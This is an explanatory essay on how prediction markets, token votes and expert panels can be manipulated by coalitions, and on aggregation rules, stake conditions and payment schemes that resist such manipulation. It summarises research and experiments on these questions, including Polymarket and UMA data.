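Some blockchain systems make attacks costly by requiring participants to lock up a stake, a deposit the system can confiscate if they cheat. Restaking lets participants use the same stake to back several services. This resembles having the same people on several channels, because a coalition can attack all the services but lose its stake only once.

*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) defines a restaking network as secure if no group of participants can gain more than its total stake by corrupting a set of services. In one example, three participants with a stake of 1 each can corrupt four services worth 1 each, gaining 4 and losing 3. Checking a large network for such attacks is difficult because it requires considering combinations of participants and services. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025) prove in *Elastic Restaking Networks* that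 the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, so they look for simpler conditions that guarantee security.

Liu and colleagues adapt this approach to votes that settle prediction markets. Each voter i has a stake sᵢ and can pledge any part of it to each disputed market, and the same stake may back several markets. Market j has three relevant quantities:

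- gⱼ, the most a coalition could gain from a false settlement
- tⱼ, the share of the pledged stake needed to control the vote
- Wⱼ, the total stake that voters have pledged to it

In an attack, voter i uses an amount aᵢⱼ of their pledge to support a false outcome in market j. The coalition corrupts the market if these amounts add up to at least tⱼWⱼ. Its payoff is

Σⱼ gⱼ − Σᵢ min(sᵢ, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ)

where j runs over the markets it corrupts. The first term is the total gain. The second is the total loss: each voter loses the stake they used in the successful attacks, but never more than they own. The votes are economically secure if no attack has a positive payoff.

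Suppose three markets each have a possible gain of 50, a threshold of one half and 100 pledged. One voter has a stake of 50 and pledges all of it to every market, while other voters supply the remaining 50 in each. If this voter corrupts one market, they gain 50 and lose 50, so they make no profit, and each market looks safe when examined separately. But if they corrupt all three, they gain 150 and still lose only 50, for a profit of 100.

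To rule this out, Liu and colleagues first define the stake a market requires, Rⱼ = gⱼ/tⱼ. In the example this is 50 divided by one half, or 100. The protocol lets a group of markets proceed to a vote only if two conditions hold:

1. Every market has at least the stake it requires, so Wⱼ ≥ Rⱼ.
2. No voter carries more than their stake can cover. The protocol divides each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to their pledges, and each voter's shares must add up to no more than sᵢ. In symbols, Σⱼ Rⱼwᵢⱼ/Wⱼ ≤ sᵢ, where wᵢⱼ is the amount voter i pledges to market j.

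The three markets meet the first condition but not the second. The voter with a stake of 50 accounts for half of each market's requirement, or 150 in total.

Liu and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, no coalition can profit. In the proof, they charge each attacker Rⱼ/Wⱼ for every unit of stake used against market j. Since the attackers must control at least tⱼWⱼ, the charges for market j add up to at least tⱼRⱼ, which equals the gain gⱼ. By the first condition, Rⱼ/Wⱼ is at most 1, so no attacker is charged more than the stake they use. By the second condition, no attacker's charges across all markets exceed their whole stake. Each attacker loses the smaller of these two limits, so total losses are at least as large as total charges, which are at least as large as total gains.

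The three markets would be secure with six voters who each have a stake of 50 and pledge all of it to every market. Each market would have 300 pledged, and each voter would carry a sixth of each requirement, for a total of 50, which equals the voter's stake. Controlling the votes would take three voters, who could gain 150 but would lose their combined stake of 150. The six voters' total stake is 300, the sum of the three requirements. It could not be lower, because adding the second condition over all voters shows that their total stake must at least equal the total requirement. Reusing stake gives voters more freedom in where they pledge it, but it does not reduce the amount needed to secure all the markets together.

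In this repaired example the attack only just fails, which leaves no margin for error. Durvasula and Roughgarden show that if a sudden fault destroys some stake, an attack may become profitable, and the stake lost in that attack may make another profitable. They prove that if attack costs always exceed profits by at least 10%, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake can lead to a total loss of no more than 1.1%.

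### How much stake real markets would need

Liu and colleagues applied their model to 3,029 Polymarket markets in which someone had challenged the proposed outcome before June 2026. They used each market's open interest (the value of outstanding bets) as the possible gain, and took voters' stakes from the records of UMA, Polymarket's dispute system. They set the threshold at 65%, as UMA does, so a market with $1 million outstanding requires about $1.54 million in stake.

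In 24 of the markets (0.8%), the requirement exceeded everything that UMA's voters had staked. A coalition could have gained more from these markets than the value of the stake needed to control the vote. Liu and colleagues excluded them and calculated the reward needed to attract enough voters to the rest. The reward has to cover what it costs voters to check the evidence, which nobody records, so they simulated average costs of $0.20, $1 and $4 per check. Rewards of about $20, $120 and $480 per market, respectively, would have been enough for 99% of the markets. A proposer's bond on UMA is typically $750, so a single forfeited bond would cover even the largest of these rewards.

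These figures treat each market separately and so leave out joint attacks. To account for them, the study grouped the markets into 401 batches by voting round, 324 of which contained more than one market, and set rewards that would attract enough stake to meet both conditions for the whole batch. With checks at $4, 95% of batches needed rewards of about $435 or less, but the 99th percentile was about $4,000. The study also tested hypothetical batches of five markets with $1 million outstanding in each. On some dates, UMA's voters did not have enough stake to secure these batches, and the problem has grown since 2025 as the dollar value of their stake has fallen.

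The results suggest that protection against joint attacks would usually be cheap if the model's assumptions hold. The model assumes that somebody appeals every false result, and that a reviewer then correctly identifies it and confiscates the stake behind it. The reviewer does not reverse the settlement, so the threat of confiscation is the only deterrent in the model. If a coalition can bribe the reviewer, it no longer risks its stake, and the attack may cost only the bribe. The model also assumes that each market has a clear correct outcome, which excludes disputes about what a badly worded question means.

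An attacker may also stand to gain more than a market's open interest suggests. If an organisation releases $1 million when a market settles as "yes", a coalition might corrupt that market even if it has only $10,000 outstanding. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warn that token votes can fail when an attacker's outside payoff exceeds the security behind the vote. They add that the top five UMA wallets control 45.6% of votes and the top 13 control more than 65%, which is enough to pass a result. That concentration became a concern after a disputed market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. If a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper.

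Finally, the theorem covers many votes of the same kind, not a mixture of channels. In the theorem, each corrupted market brings its own gain, and a reviewer can confiscate the stake. The organisation's coalition, by contrast, wants a single prize, which it receives only if it wins enough channels, and much of its spending goes on bribes and losing trades. The theorem is still useful when the same people or the same money protect several channels. The organisation should then compare what they could lose with everything they could gain by betraying all of those channels together.

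### When one channel pays for an attack on another

A coalition can also offset its costs by betting on the verdict it wants. In the earlier case where the same people vote and sit on the panel, and all three channels must approve, the attack costs 95. If the coalition also holds market contracts that earn it 40 when the organisation accepts the project, its net cost falls to 55 and the attack makes a profit of 5.

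| Combining rule | Situation | Net cost of forcing acceptance | Profit from a prize of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of channels | Costs add | 70 | −10 |
| Majority of channels | Same people vote and sit on the panel | 45 | 15 |
| All must approve | Costs add | 120 | −60 |
| All must approve | Same people vote and sit on the panel | 95 | −35 |
| All must approve | Same people, and a winning bet of 40 | 55 | 5 |

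This kind of bet needs a contract whose payout depends on the decision, or on something else the coalition can influence. A contract that pays only if the project recovers its cost within two years would not normally help the coalition, because accepting a bad project does not make it succeed.

Profits in one market can cover the losses from manipulating another, as in the Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied. Pushing the price of Bitcoin on Binance just before a contract closes usually loses money, because the price soon falls back. A trader who holds the right Polymarket contract can more than make up the loss. Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as likely used for manipulation, about one in 300 of those that traded the contract. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million on Polymarket in the cycles the study classed as manipulated and broke even in the rest. The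 figure excludes any losses their owners had on Binance, because the public blockchain records only the Polymarket side.

The manipulated cycles were also more common at night and at weekends, when fewer people trade and a given sum moves the price further. Measuring the cost of an attack during busy hours would therefore overestimate what a coalition has to spend, because it can wait until an attack is cheaper.

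Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average removed most of the profit. Moving the price on Binance was no harder than before, but a push in the last ten seconds now moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, so the bet no longer earned enough to cover the cost of the push. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the same definition made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles. Over an equally long period afterwards, the same wallets made $8,000.

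### Betting on a vote and then casting it

Members of an organisation may be able to bet on a decision they will later help make. Chakraborty and Das (2014) model this with two people, Alice and Bob, in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, and develop the analysis further in *Trading On A Rigged Game*.

Alice and Bob each receive some private information about the question. In the first stage, they can trade a contract with an automated market maker, at a starting price of 50 cents. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, but he stays out with a known probability. In the second stage, both vote yes or no, and the contract pays $1 for two yes votes, 50 cents for a split and nothing for two no votes. If Bob has not traded, he votes honestly. Each trader casts whichever vote earns them the most money.

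One can solve the game by working backwards. If Alice has pushed the price above 50 cents, she profits from a high result, so she will vote yes regardless of her private information. Bob can infer this from the price, so he can either vote yes and push the price to $1 or vote no and push it back to 50 cents. Either way, he knows the result in advance and can trade on it without risk.

Bob's choice depends on how far Alice has moved the price. In a market with the widely used logarithmic scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q earns an amount proportional to ln(q/p) if the contract pays $1, and to the average of ln(q/p) and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it pays 50 cents. Suppose the multiplier is $100 and Alice has moved the price to 80 cents. Bob then earns 100 × ln(1/0.8), or about $22.30, by joining her, and the same amount by voting no. Joining her pays more at any price between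 50 and 80 cents, but opposing her pays more above 80 cents, so Alice can't push the price past that point without giving Bob a reason to vote no.

If she stops there and Bob joins her, she earns about $47 and he earns $22.30. Together they take $69.30, the most the market maker can lose. Alice gets 68% of the profit under this rule, and 75% or 78% under the two other standard rules Chakraborty and Das examine. If she thinks Bob's private information favours a no vote, she trades in the other direction and sets the price at 20 cents. Once Bob trades, his information has no effect on the result. They don't have to communicate or promise each other anything, because Bob can infer from the price how Alice will vote and the market maker pays them both.

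Alice takes a risk, however, because Bob might stay out of the market and vote honestly. If this is likely enough, she does better to set the price at her true expectation of the result. An observer can then work out her private information from the price, provided that this information also told her something about Bob's. But even a small chance that Bob will trade can be enough for collusion. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 52% chance that Bob's information favours no, and she sets the collusive price unless the probability that he stays out is above 83%. In another, she is 82% sure, and the threshold rises to 96% because an honest Bob would probably vote her way anyway, so she has little to lose by setting the collusive price.

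This makes the market an unreliable check on the vote. Bob knows the result when he trades, and he moves the final price to match it exactly. The same two people would therefore produce both the price and the verdict, perhaps against what they privately believed. Over a long record of such decisions, the market would look like a perfect forecaster, and its agreement with the vote would look like strong evidence for the verdict.

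Chakraborty and Das chose a small group because people have little reason to manipulate a result they can barely affect. A member with one of 10,000 votes could not collude in this way, though a large token holder or a member of a five-person panel might. Adding honest voters who do not trade complicates the equilibria, but both kinds still exist. Chakraborty and Das also assume that whether Bob trades is random. If he could choose, he would presumably trade for the riskless profit.

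The setting is realistic. Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a prediction market platform where the people who vote on outcomes can also bet on them. Similarly, employees who bet on when their company will release its software may be able to delay the release.

### When a new channel adds security

A single inequality covers all of these cases. A coalition can profit from attacking a set of channels if

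prize > separate attack costs − savings from overlap − profits from side bets

Costs add when the last two terms are zero. This requires the channels to have different participants, who put separate money at risk and have nothing to gain from the other channels' verdicts. It also requires that manipulating one channel does not persuade honest participants in another. If panellists revise their opinions when the market price rises, for example, the money a coalition spends on manipulating the market also covers part of the cost of manipulating the panel.

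A coalition spends less when one bribe, stake or source of influence works on several channels. An organisation can reduce this overlap by barring panellists from voting, but a ban based on names will not help if one owner controls several accounts. A coalition can also recover its costs by betting on a result it helps to produce. Barring voters from the market is hard to enforce when traders are anonymous, and a voter can ask a friend to place the bet. Settlement rules that are harder to influence, such as Polymarket's 60-second average, do not require knowing who is trading.

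When every channel must approve, adding a channel makes a bad project harder to force through only if the channel's own attack cost is greater than the savings and side profits it creates. In the example, manipulating the market costs 50 but lets the coalition win 40 by betting, so the market adds only 10 to the cost of the attack. A market can even make a bad project easier to force through when it isn't part of the combining rule. If the organisation requires approval from a vote and a panel with no members in common, and manipulating both costs 70, the decision is safe against a prize of 60. But if an outside website offers bets on the decision and the coalition can win 40 there, the net cost of the attack falls to 30, which is less than the prize.

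All of this depends on numbers that an organisation can only estimate. Durvasula and Roughgarden take the profits from an attack as given and call estimating them in practice an important open problem. Bribes and outside bets are hard to observe, and both make an attack cheaper than it looks. An organisation that calculates an attack cost of 70 should therefore be reluctant to use its channels to make a decision worth 60 to an attacker.

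## Combining rules that tolerate dishonest channels

An organisation that can't make its channels harder to attack can still change how it combines them. Under some combining rules, a coalition can determine the decision by controlling one channel, while under others it must control most of them.

### Averages, medians and unanimous approval

Suppose the project is bad. Honest channels would put its chance of success at 0.20 (the market), 0.25 (the members) and 0.30 (the panel), and the organisation accepts any project rated above 0.50. The average and the median are both 0.25. If a coalition raises the panel's report to 0.90, the average rises to 0.45 but the median stays at 0.25. If the coalition raises the market's report instead, the median moves to 0.30, the higher of the two remaining honest estimates, and a more extreme lie would move it no further. If the coalition raises two reports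 to 0.90, the median becomes 0.90.

Averaging still rejects the project here when one channel falsely reports 0.90, but replacing the market's 0.20 with 1.00 raises the average to 0.52, and the project passes. If the honest channels all reported 0.40, any false report above 0.70 would get the project approved, and a report of 0.71 could easily look like honest disagreement.

The median of three estimates is above 0.50 exactly when at least two of them are, so accepting or rejecting based on the median gives the same result as following the majority of channels.

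| Combining rule for three channels | Channels needed to force a bad proposal through | Channels needed to block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Average | One can be enough | One can be enough |
| Median or majority | Two | Two |
| Approval by all | Three | One |

If a proposal needs q approvals from n channels, a coalition must control q channels to force it through and n − q + 1 to block it. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising q by one means the coalition needs one more channel to force a proposal through and one fewer to block it.

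These counts assume that the honest channels are always right. If each honest channel errs 10% of the time, independently, a coalition that controls one of three channels wins under majority rule whenever at least one of the other two errs, which happens 19% of the time. The organisation would do better to rely on a single honest channel, if it could identify one. If all three channels must approve, the coalition gets a bad project through only 1% of the time, but it can block every good one.

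### Discarding extreme reports

A trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is a common compromise between the average and the median when there are more than three reports. Libor, an interest-rate benchmark, was calculated this way from a panel's reports. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) examines when a trimmed average is the best possible rule.

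In Guo and Kong's model, n experts each receive a piece of evidence that points to "yes" or "no", and all are equally accurate. Honest experts report what their evidence indicates. Up to k experts are dishonest. They know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can collude. The organisation doesn't know how the honest experts' errors are correlated. Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is how much its expected error exceeds that of an ideal observer who knows the correlations and sees only the honest reports. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

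When error means the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, the best rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With ten experts, of whom two may be dishonest, the forecast is 0 if two or fewer say yes and 1 if eight or more do. If six say yes, four yes reports and two no reports remain, and the forecast is 0.67. A view that only two experts hold might come entirely from the dishonest ones, so it gets no weight. To prove that no rule does better, Guo and Kong construct one combination of honest errors and lies on which every rule has at least a certain regret, and show that the trimmed average's regret never exceeds that amount.

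The result holds only if the share of dishonest experts is small enough. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each honest expert is right with probability p, Guo and Kong's condition simplifies to a share of at most

1 − 1/(2p)

If honest experts are right 80% of the time, the limit is reached when 37.5% of the group is dishonest, because the honest experts who are right then make up exactly half of the group (80% of 62.5%). The same formula gave the limit on how often voters can copy an opinion leader, because a voter who copies a mistaken leader does as much damage as one who lies.

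As the share of dishonest experts rises to this limit, the worst-case regret rises to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Beyond this limit, the best rule ignores the experts and always gives the same answer.

With three channels, one of which may be dishonest, trimming leaves only the median. If honest channels are right 90% of the time, the limit on the dishonest share is 44%, so one in three is within it. The worst-case regret is 20%, slightly more than the 19% above, because in the worst case the two honest channels never err on the same decision.

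Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the same pictures to decide, for example, whether an image showed a cat. They then added classifiers that always contradicted the majority. Averaging did well against a few of these but quickly got worse as more were added. Majority voting stayed close to the best rule, at about 96% accuracy, compared with 98% for a model trained on all the pictures. The honest classifiers were accurate enough that the added ones rarely changed the majority.

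The organisation must know roughly how many experts may be dishonest, and regret grows in proportion to the error in its estimate. A more serious limitation is that all experts in the model are equally well informed. When Guo and Kong allow more varied evidence and reports, they find that even a small dishonest group can do great damage. If a single panellist might know something decisive about the project, discarding extreme views could remove that panellist's, but keeping them would let a liar claim the same knowledge.

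### A guaranteed chance of being right

Wang, Muller and Sun (2024), in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, assume that each source is honest with some probability, rather than that the number of dishonest sources has a known limit. Honest sources report the truth, while dishonest ones know the combining rule and report whatever serves them. They look for the rule with the highest guaranteed chance of being right, whatever the dishonest sources report.

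No rule can give this guarantee in every situation. Suppose the market and the members favour the project and the panel opposes it. The organisation should accept if the market and the members are the honest channels, but reject if only the panel is honest. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule gets one case wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that a rule can protect the decision across a given collection of possible honest sets if and only if every two sets in the collection share at least one source.

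For three channels, this leaves two kinds of rule worth considering: following the majority, which is right whenever at least two channels are honest, and following one channel, which is right whenever that channel is honest. Requiring all three channels to approve is certain to be right about both good and bad projects only if all three are honest.

When sources are honest or dishonest independently of one another, the best rule is to find the most probable set of honest sources that could have produced the reports, and believe it. If the three channels are each honest 90% of the time, this means following the majority, which is right at least 97.2% of the time. If they are honest with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rule means always following the first channel, which is right at least 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the majority.

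Collusion makes the problem harder when it affects which sources the organisation consults. For example, one person may run several accounts, so finding one dishonest source makes it more likely that others are dishonest too. The organisation then needs a probability for every possible set of honest sources. There are 2,048 such sets with 11 sources and more than a billion with 30. It must choose the most probable collection of sets in which every two overlap. Wang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard by showing that a fast method would also solve the well-known hard problem of finding whether a network contains a group of a given size in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

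An organisation with three channels can compare the options by hand. In the earlier case where a coalition attacks each possible pair of channels in 5% of decisions, a majority is right 85% of the time and any single channel is right 90% of the time. Tossing a coin whenever the channels disagree raises this to 92.5%, because the coalition can't control the coin. Wang and colleagues give an example with 11 sources in which choosing at random between well-supported answers raises the guarantee from 79% to 83.5%.

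A small organisation will have difficulty finding the probabilities, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to do so. A record of past decisions is as poor a guide to the probabilities as to correlation.

### A quota that correlation does not affect

Another approach is to choose a rule whose accuracy doesn't depend on how strongly votes are correlated. *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2009) studies juries whose members are equally accurate and in which every pair of votes has the same correlation. It shows that correlation has no effect on the chance of a correct verdict when a certain number of votes is required. Positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely if fewer votes are required, and more likely if more are required.

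If votes depend on one another only in pairs, with no further dependence among three or more, this quota is 1 + (n − 1)p, where n is the number of members and p is the probability that each is right. For 11 members who are each right 70% of the time, it is eight. A good project that needs eight approvals then passes 57% of the time, whatever the correlation. That is much less often than the 92% it would achieve with independent votes and a simple majority, and less often than the 70% it would achieve if a single member decided. Kaniovski and Zaigraev note that a jury may be less accurate under their quota than under majority rule.

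The quota also stabilizes only one kind of decision. Under this rule, four votes are enough to reject a bad project. Because four is below eight, positive correlation makes a correct rejection less likely.

The quota also offers little protection against manipulation, because it is chosen on the assumption that each member's accuracy is fixed, and a bribe changes that accuracy. If a coalition pays three of the 11 members to oppose a good project, the project passes only if all eight of the others approve. If their votes are independent, it passes about 6% of the time, compared with 55% under a simple majority.

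### Experts who agree on their reports

An organisation could try to pay for honest reports instead of filtering out dishonest ones. A scoring rule pays an expert according to the probability they reported and what then happened. Under one version of the quadratic rule, an expert who reports probability p receives $1 − (1 − p)² if the event occurs and $1 − p² if it does not. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that an expert acting alone maximises their expected payment only by reporting what they believe.

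Experts acting together can do better by misreporting. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three experts who believe the chance of rain is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Reports | Total payment if it rains | Total payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | $1.84 | $2.44 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | $1.92 | $2.52 |

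By agreeing on 0.4, they earn eight cents more whatever the weather, and they can share the gain so that each of them is better off. They have this incentive even if none of them wants a particular verdict. The average of their reports happens to be the same as before, but the organisation now sees three experts in perfect agreement and may place too much confidence in the forecast. It also can't learn which expert is the most accurate. The experts could have agreed on any number between about 0.38 and 0.43 and still made a riskless profit, so they could have changed the average too.

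Chun and Shachter proved in 2011 that every strictly proper scoring rule allows this kind of profit when experts disagree, and doubted that any payment scheme could combine strict incentives for honesty with protection against it. Freeman and colleagues found several schemes that come close:

- If experts may not report probabilities too near 0 or 1, a scheme that links each expert's payment to everyone's reports removes the riskless profit. But with five experts and reports limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, it may require payments on the order of $10 trillion. Scaling the payments down leaves experts with almost no reason to care what they report when the average is near 0.5.
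- The organisation can pay a fixed sum to each expert who was on the right side of 50%. This also prevents riskless collusion, but an expert who believes 0.9 then has no reason to say so instead of 0.6.
- It can pay everyone the score of the median report. No expert gains by misreporting, but the best and worst forecasters receive the same amount.

They also combine the last two schemes, adding a small payment for the median to the fixed sum. If the event occurs, experts who reported 1 then earn more than those who reported 0. Under this combined scheme, honesty is never worse than lying and is sometimes better.

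Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, then found a scheme of the kind that Chun and Shachter had thought unlikely. With two experts, each receives their own quadratic score minus the other's, so the payments add up to zero and the pair cannot gain by colluding. With larger groups, the scheme subtracts from each expert's score a multiple of the score that the other experts' average forecast would earn. It also adds a term that ensures any change in a coalition's average forecast lowers the coalition's total payment under at least one outcome.

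This prevents experts from colluding for a guaranteed profit, but not from colluding on a gamble they expect to be profitable. If three experts all believe the chance is 50%, each can expect to earn more if they all report 100%. Such collusion would change the verdict itself, whereas under the ordinary quadratic rule collusion only hid the experts' disagreement. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether any strictly proper scheme can also prevent this kind of collusion.

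All these schemes assume that experts care only about their forecast payments. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who believes the probability is 0.20 but reports 0.90 expects to earn 49 cents less than by reporting honestly, so a coalition can make the false report worthwhile by offering 50 cents.

### Adding a gatekeeper

When no formula is good enough, an organisation can appoint a reviewer to stop suspicious proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that markets which decide proposals need such a reviewer, who then becomes a target.

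The post considers a form of futarchy in which a proposal passes if traders value the organisation's token at least 2% more with the proposal than without it. In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that nobody needs. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To get the proposal passed, the proposer must hold the token's price in the "pass" market at $1.02, overpaying by four cents per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the manipulation costs $400,000 and the proposer makes a net gain of $600,000. If the proposal fails, the trades are void and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it.

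Other traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to make the attack unprofitable. Many may not want to, because selling means giving up their stake in the organisation if the proposal passes. A holder who dislikes the proposal may still prefer a token that has lost a little value to cash. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help if they had enough capital and were willing to risk it.

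Another attack works without any false price. A company that supplies trading funds for the token demands a $500,000 renewal for a service worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if the organisation refuses. The token would be worth $0.99 if the proposal is accepted, and the threat lowers its value after a rejection from $1.00 to $0.965. The proposal therefore clears the 2% hurdle, and traders are right that paying is better than being sabotaged. The organisation would be better off with a reputation for never paying, but it can't commit to that while a market decides each proposal separately. A reviewer could refuse to consider any proposal that comes with a threat.

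A commenter on the post objects that traders would lower the token's price by more than in these examples. If an organisation lets someone extract 2% of its value, others will probably try the same, so the token might lose 5% to 10%. This seems plausible and would make the attacks harder. The post's author answers that some holders would keep their tokens even at that discount, and that a severe enough threat would outweigh the discount. The examples are hypothetical, so they show that such attacks can be profitable but not how often they would be.

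A reviewer with a veto adds another channel to a system in which every channel must approve a proposal. To force a bad proposal through, a coalition must now win over the reviewer as well as the market. In the consulting example, a $100,000 bribe would still leave the proposer with a profit of $500,000, and a reviewer who was also the proposer would need no bribe. The coalition can block a good proposal by winning over the reviewer alone. The post acknowledges that reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and reject those of their opponents, so a gatekeeper prevents some market attacks but has to be trusted. The second-tier reviewer in Liu and colleagues' settlement system requires the same trust.

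If one coalition always captures the market and the reviewer together, the reviewer adds nothing. A second reviewer who watches the first helps only if the coalition can't capture that person too.

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that no combining rule can remove this dependence. If a rule is guaranteed to be right when only a certain group of channels is honest, it can be made to fail when that group is dishonest and only the others are honest. Every guarantee therefore depends on a limit to how much the coalition controls. The verdicts can't show whether that limit holds, because a two-to-one vote looks the same whether the majority or the minority is lying.

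## Experiments on manipulating markets and votes

How much a coalition can control depends on how hard each channel is to manipulate. Robin Hanson has long argued that market prices are especially hard to corrupt, and that people who want to manipulate a price can even make it more accurate. Experiments have produced conflicting results.

### How a manipulator can improve a price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, add a manipulator to a standard model of trading. The manipulator cares about trading profits but also suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the price and a target. The other traders know about the manipulator but are unsure of the target.

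Suppose traders in the organisation's market expect a manipulator to add 10 cents to the price on average. They allow for this when they trade, so the expected push has no effect. They can't allow for surprises, such as a manipulator who wants to add 15 cents this time. These surprises have nothing to do with whether the project will succeed, so a trader who knows more about the project can profit from them. Bigger surprises make this knowledge more valuable, so more people will try to acquire it.

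The simplest version of the underlying model, which the economist Albert Kyle developed in the 1980s, shows how this works in numbers. One trader knows what the contract is worth, while others buy and sell at random. The informed trader's expected profit is

½σᵥσᵤ

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the contract's value and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the random traders' net purchases. If these are 20 cents and 1,000 contracts, the profit is $100. Should it cost $150 to find out whether the project will succeed, nobody will do the research, and the price will contain no information. Now suppose a manipulator's unpredictable trades raise σᵤ to 2,000 contracts. The profit rises to $200, so the research is worth doing. Once somebody does it, the price removes half of the original uncertainty, measured as variance. Extra noise doesn't reduce this share, because the informed trader responds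 by trading more.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that the price still goes up when a manipulator buys. His claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want, and he says it is not an absolute guarantee. A coalition that saves its money for one large decision may push the price much harder on that occasion than traders expect.

The argument also requires informed traders who are outside the coalition and have enough money to bet against it. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings. More cautious traders would bet less. The contract must also settle honestly, because betting against a false price makes money only if the contract pays according to the truth. If the coalition can vote on the outcome,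 as in Chakraborty and Das's model, it can make the outcome match the price it set.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a laboratory test that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half learned the second, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some markets, certain traders received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. The other traders knew this and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect.

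This was a fairly easy test for the market, since everyone knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go. Deck and colleagues add that each manipulator would have preferred to let the others pay to push it. A coalition that shares its costs would not have this problem. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) report in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that prices in such experiments did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators.

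Oprea, Porter and colleagues then tested whether manipulating a market price misleads people who use it (*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*). Eight traders each received a clue, with a two-thirds chance of being right, about whether a ticket would pay 100 or nothing. Five observers watched the trading and guessed the answer. In some sessions, four of the traders earned a bonus for bringing the observers' guesses close to a target. These traders raised the average price by about 7 points when the target was 100 and did not change it when the target was zero. The observers' guesses were no less accurate than in sessions without the bonus.

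The observers had seen every bid and offer as it arrived. In *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, Tila and Porter showed new participants only the price histories from the same markets. When the markets had contained manipulators, these participants did no better than chance, whether they decided alone or discussed the prices in groups of three. When there had been no manipulators, individuals did better than groups. Looking up a market price and then discussing it may therefore mislead an expert panel too, although real experts would also have knowledge of their own.

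Deck and colleagues deliberately gave manipulation a better chance. Their eight traders received the same kind of clues, but in 16 of 20 rounds a manipulator joined them with a third of all the cash in the market. The manipulator knew the right answer and earned more when observers invested more in the wrong one, regardless of trading profits or losses. Traders and observers knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

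In the two sessions without manipulators, the average price had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best estimate possible from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Twenty of the 30 observers had taken part in earlier sessions, and their investments were unrelated to the truth. The other ten were new, and their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so the market had misled them.

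The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average when a manipulator was present. Deck and colleagues note a similar result from Veiga and Vorsatz, who used a robot that bought early and sold late regardless of profit. The robot made money and the human traders lost money, although the robot had no significant effect on the final price. In Hanson and Oprea's account, informed traders should profit instead.

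Two features of the design may explain the difference. Hanson and Oprea expect manipulation to attract new information and new money, but Deck and colleagues fixed the number of clues and the traders' cash, so neither could increase. The manipulators in the experiment also wanted observers to believe whatever was false, so their aims depended on the truth and weren't random noise. A coalition that wants the organisation to accept a project falls between these two cases. It wants acceptance whether the project is good or bad, but if the project is good, honest traders will probably produce the right price without help. The coalition will therefore spend most of its money when the project is bad.

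The experiment ran only one session per condition, and all 30 observers watched the same manipulated market, so a few unusual traders could have strongly affected the results. It still shows that manipulation can destroy the information in a price, which earlier experiments had given little reason to expect.

The manipulators also left traces in the trading, which rose from about 16 to 26 transactions per round when one was present. They took part in 57% of transactions but posted only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance between bids and offers still contained useful information. The five observers who earned the most followed that balance and largely ignored the price. This fits Tila and Porter's finding that observers did better when they could see the bids and offers. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit this by posting misleading orders.

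### Random bets in 817 markets

Rounds in these laboratory markets last only a few minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, a public website where people traded with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose at random whether to raise the price in each of 817 markets by five percentage points, lower it by five points or leave it alone. They then compared the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down:

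| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Each bet accounts for about half of the gap. A five-point push therefore still moved the price by nearly three points two months later. Other traders partly corrected the prices, but most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

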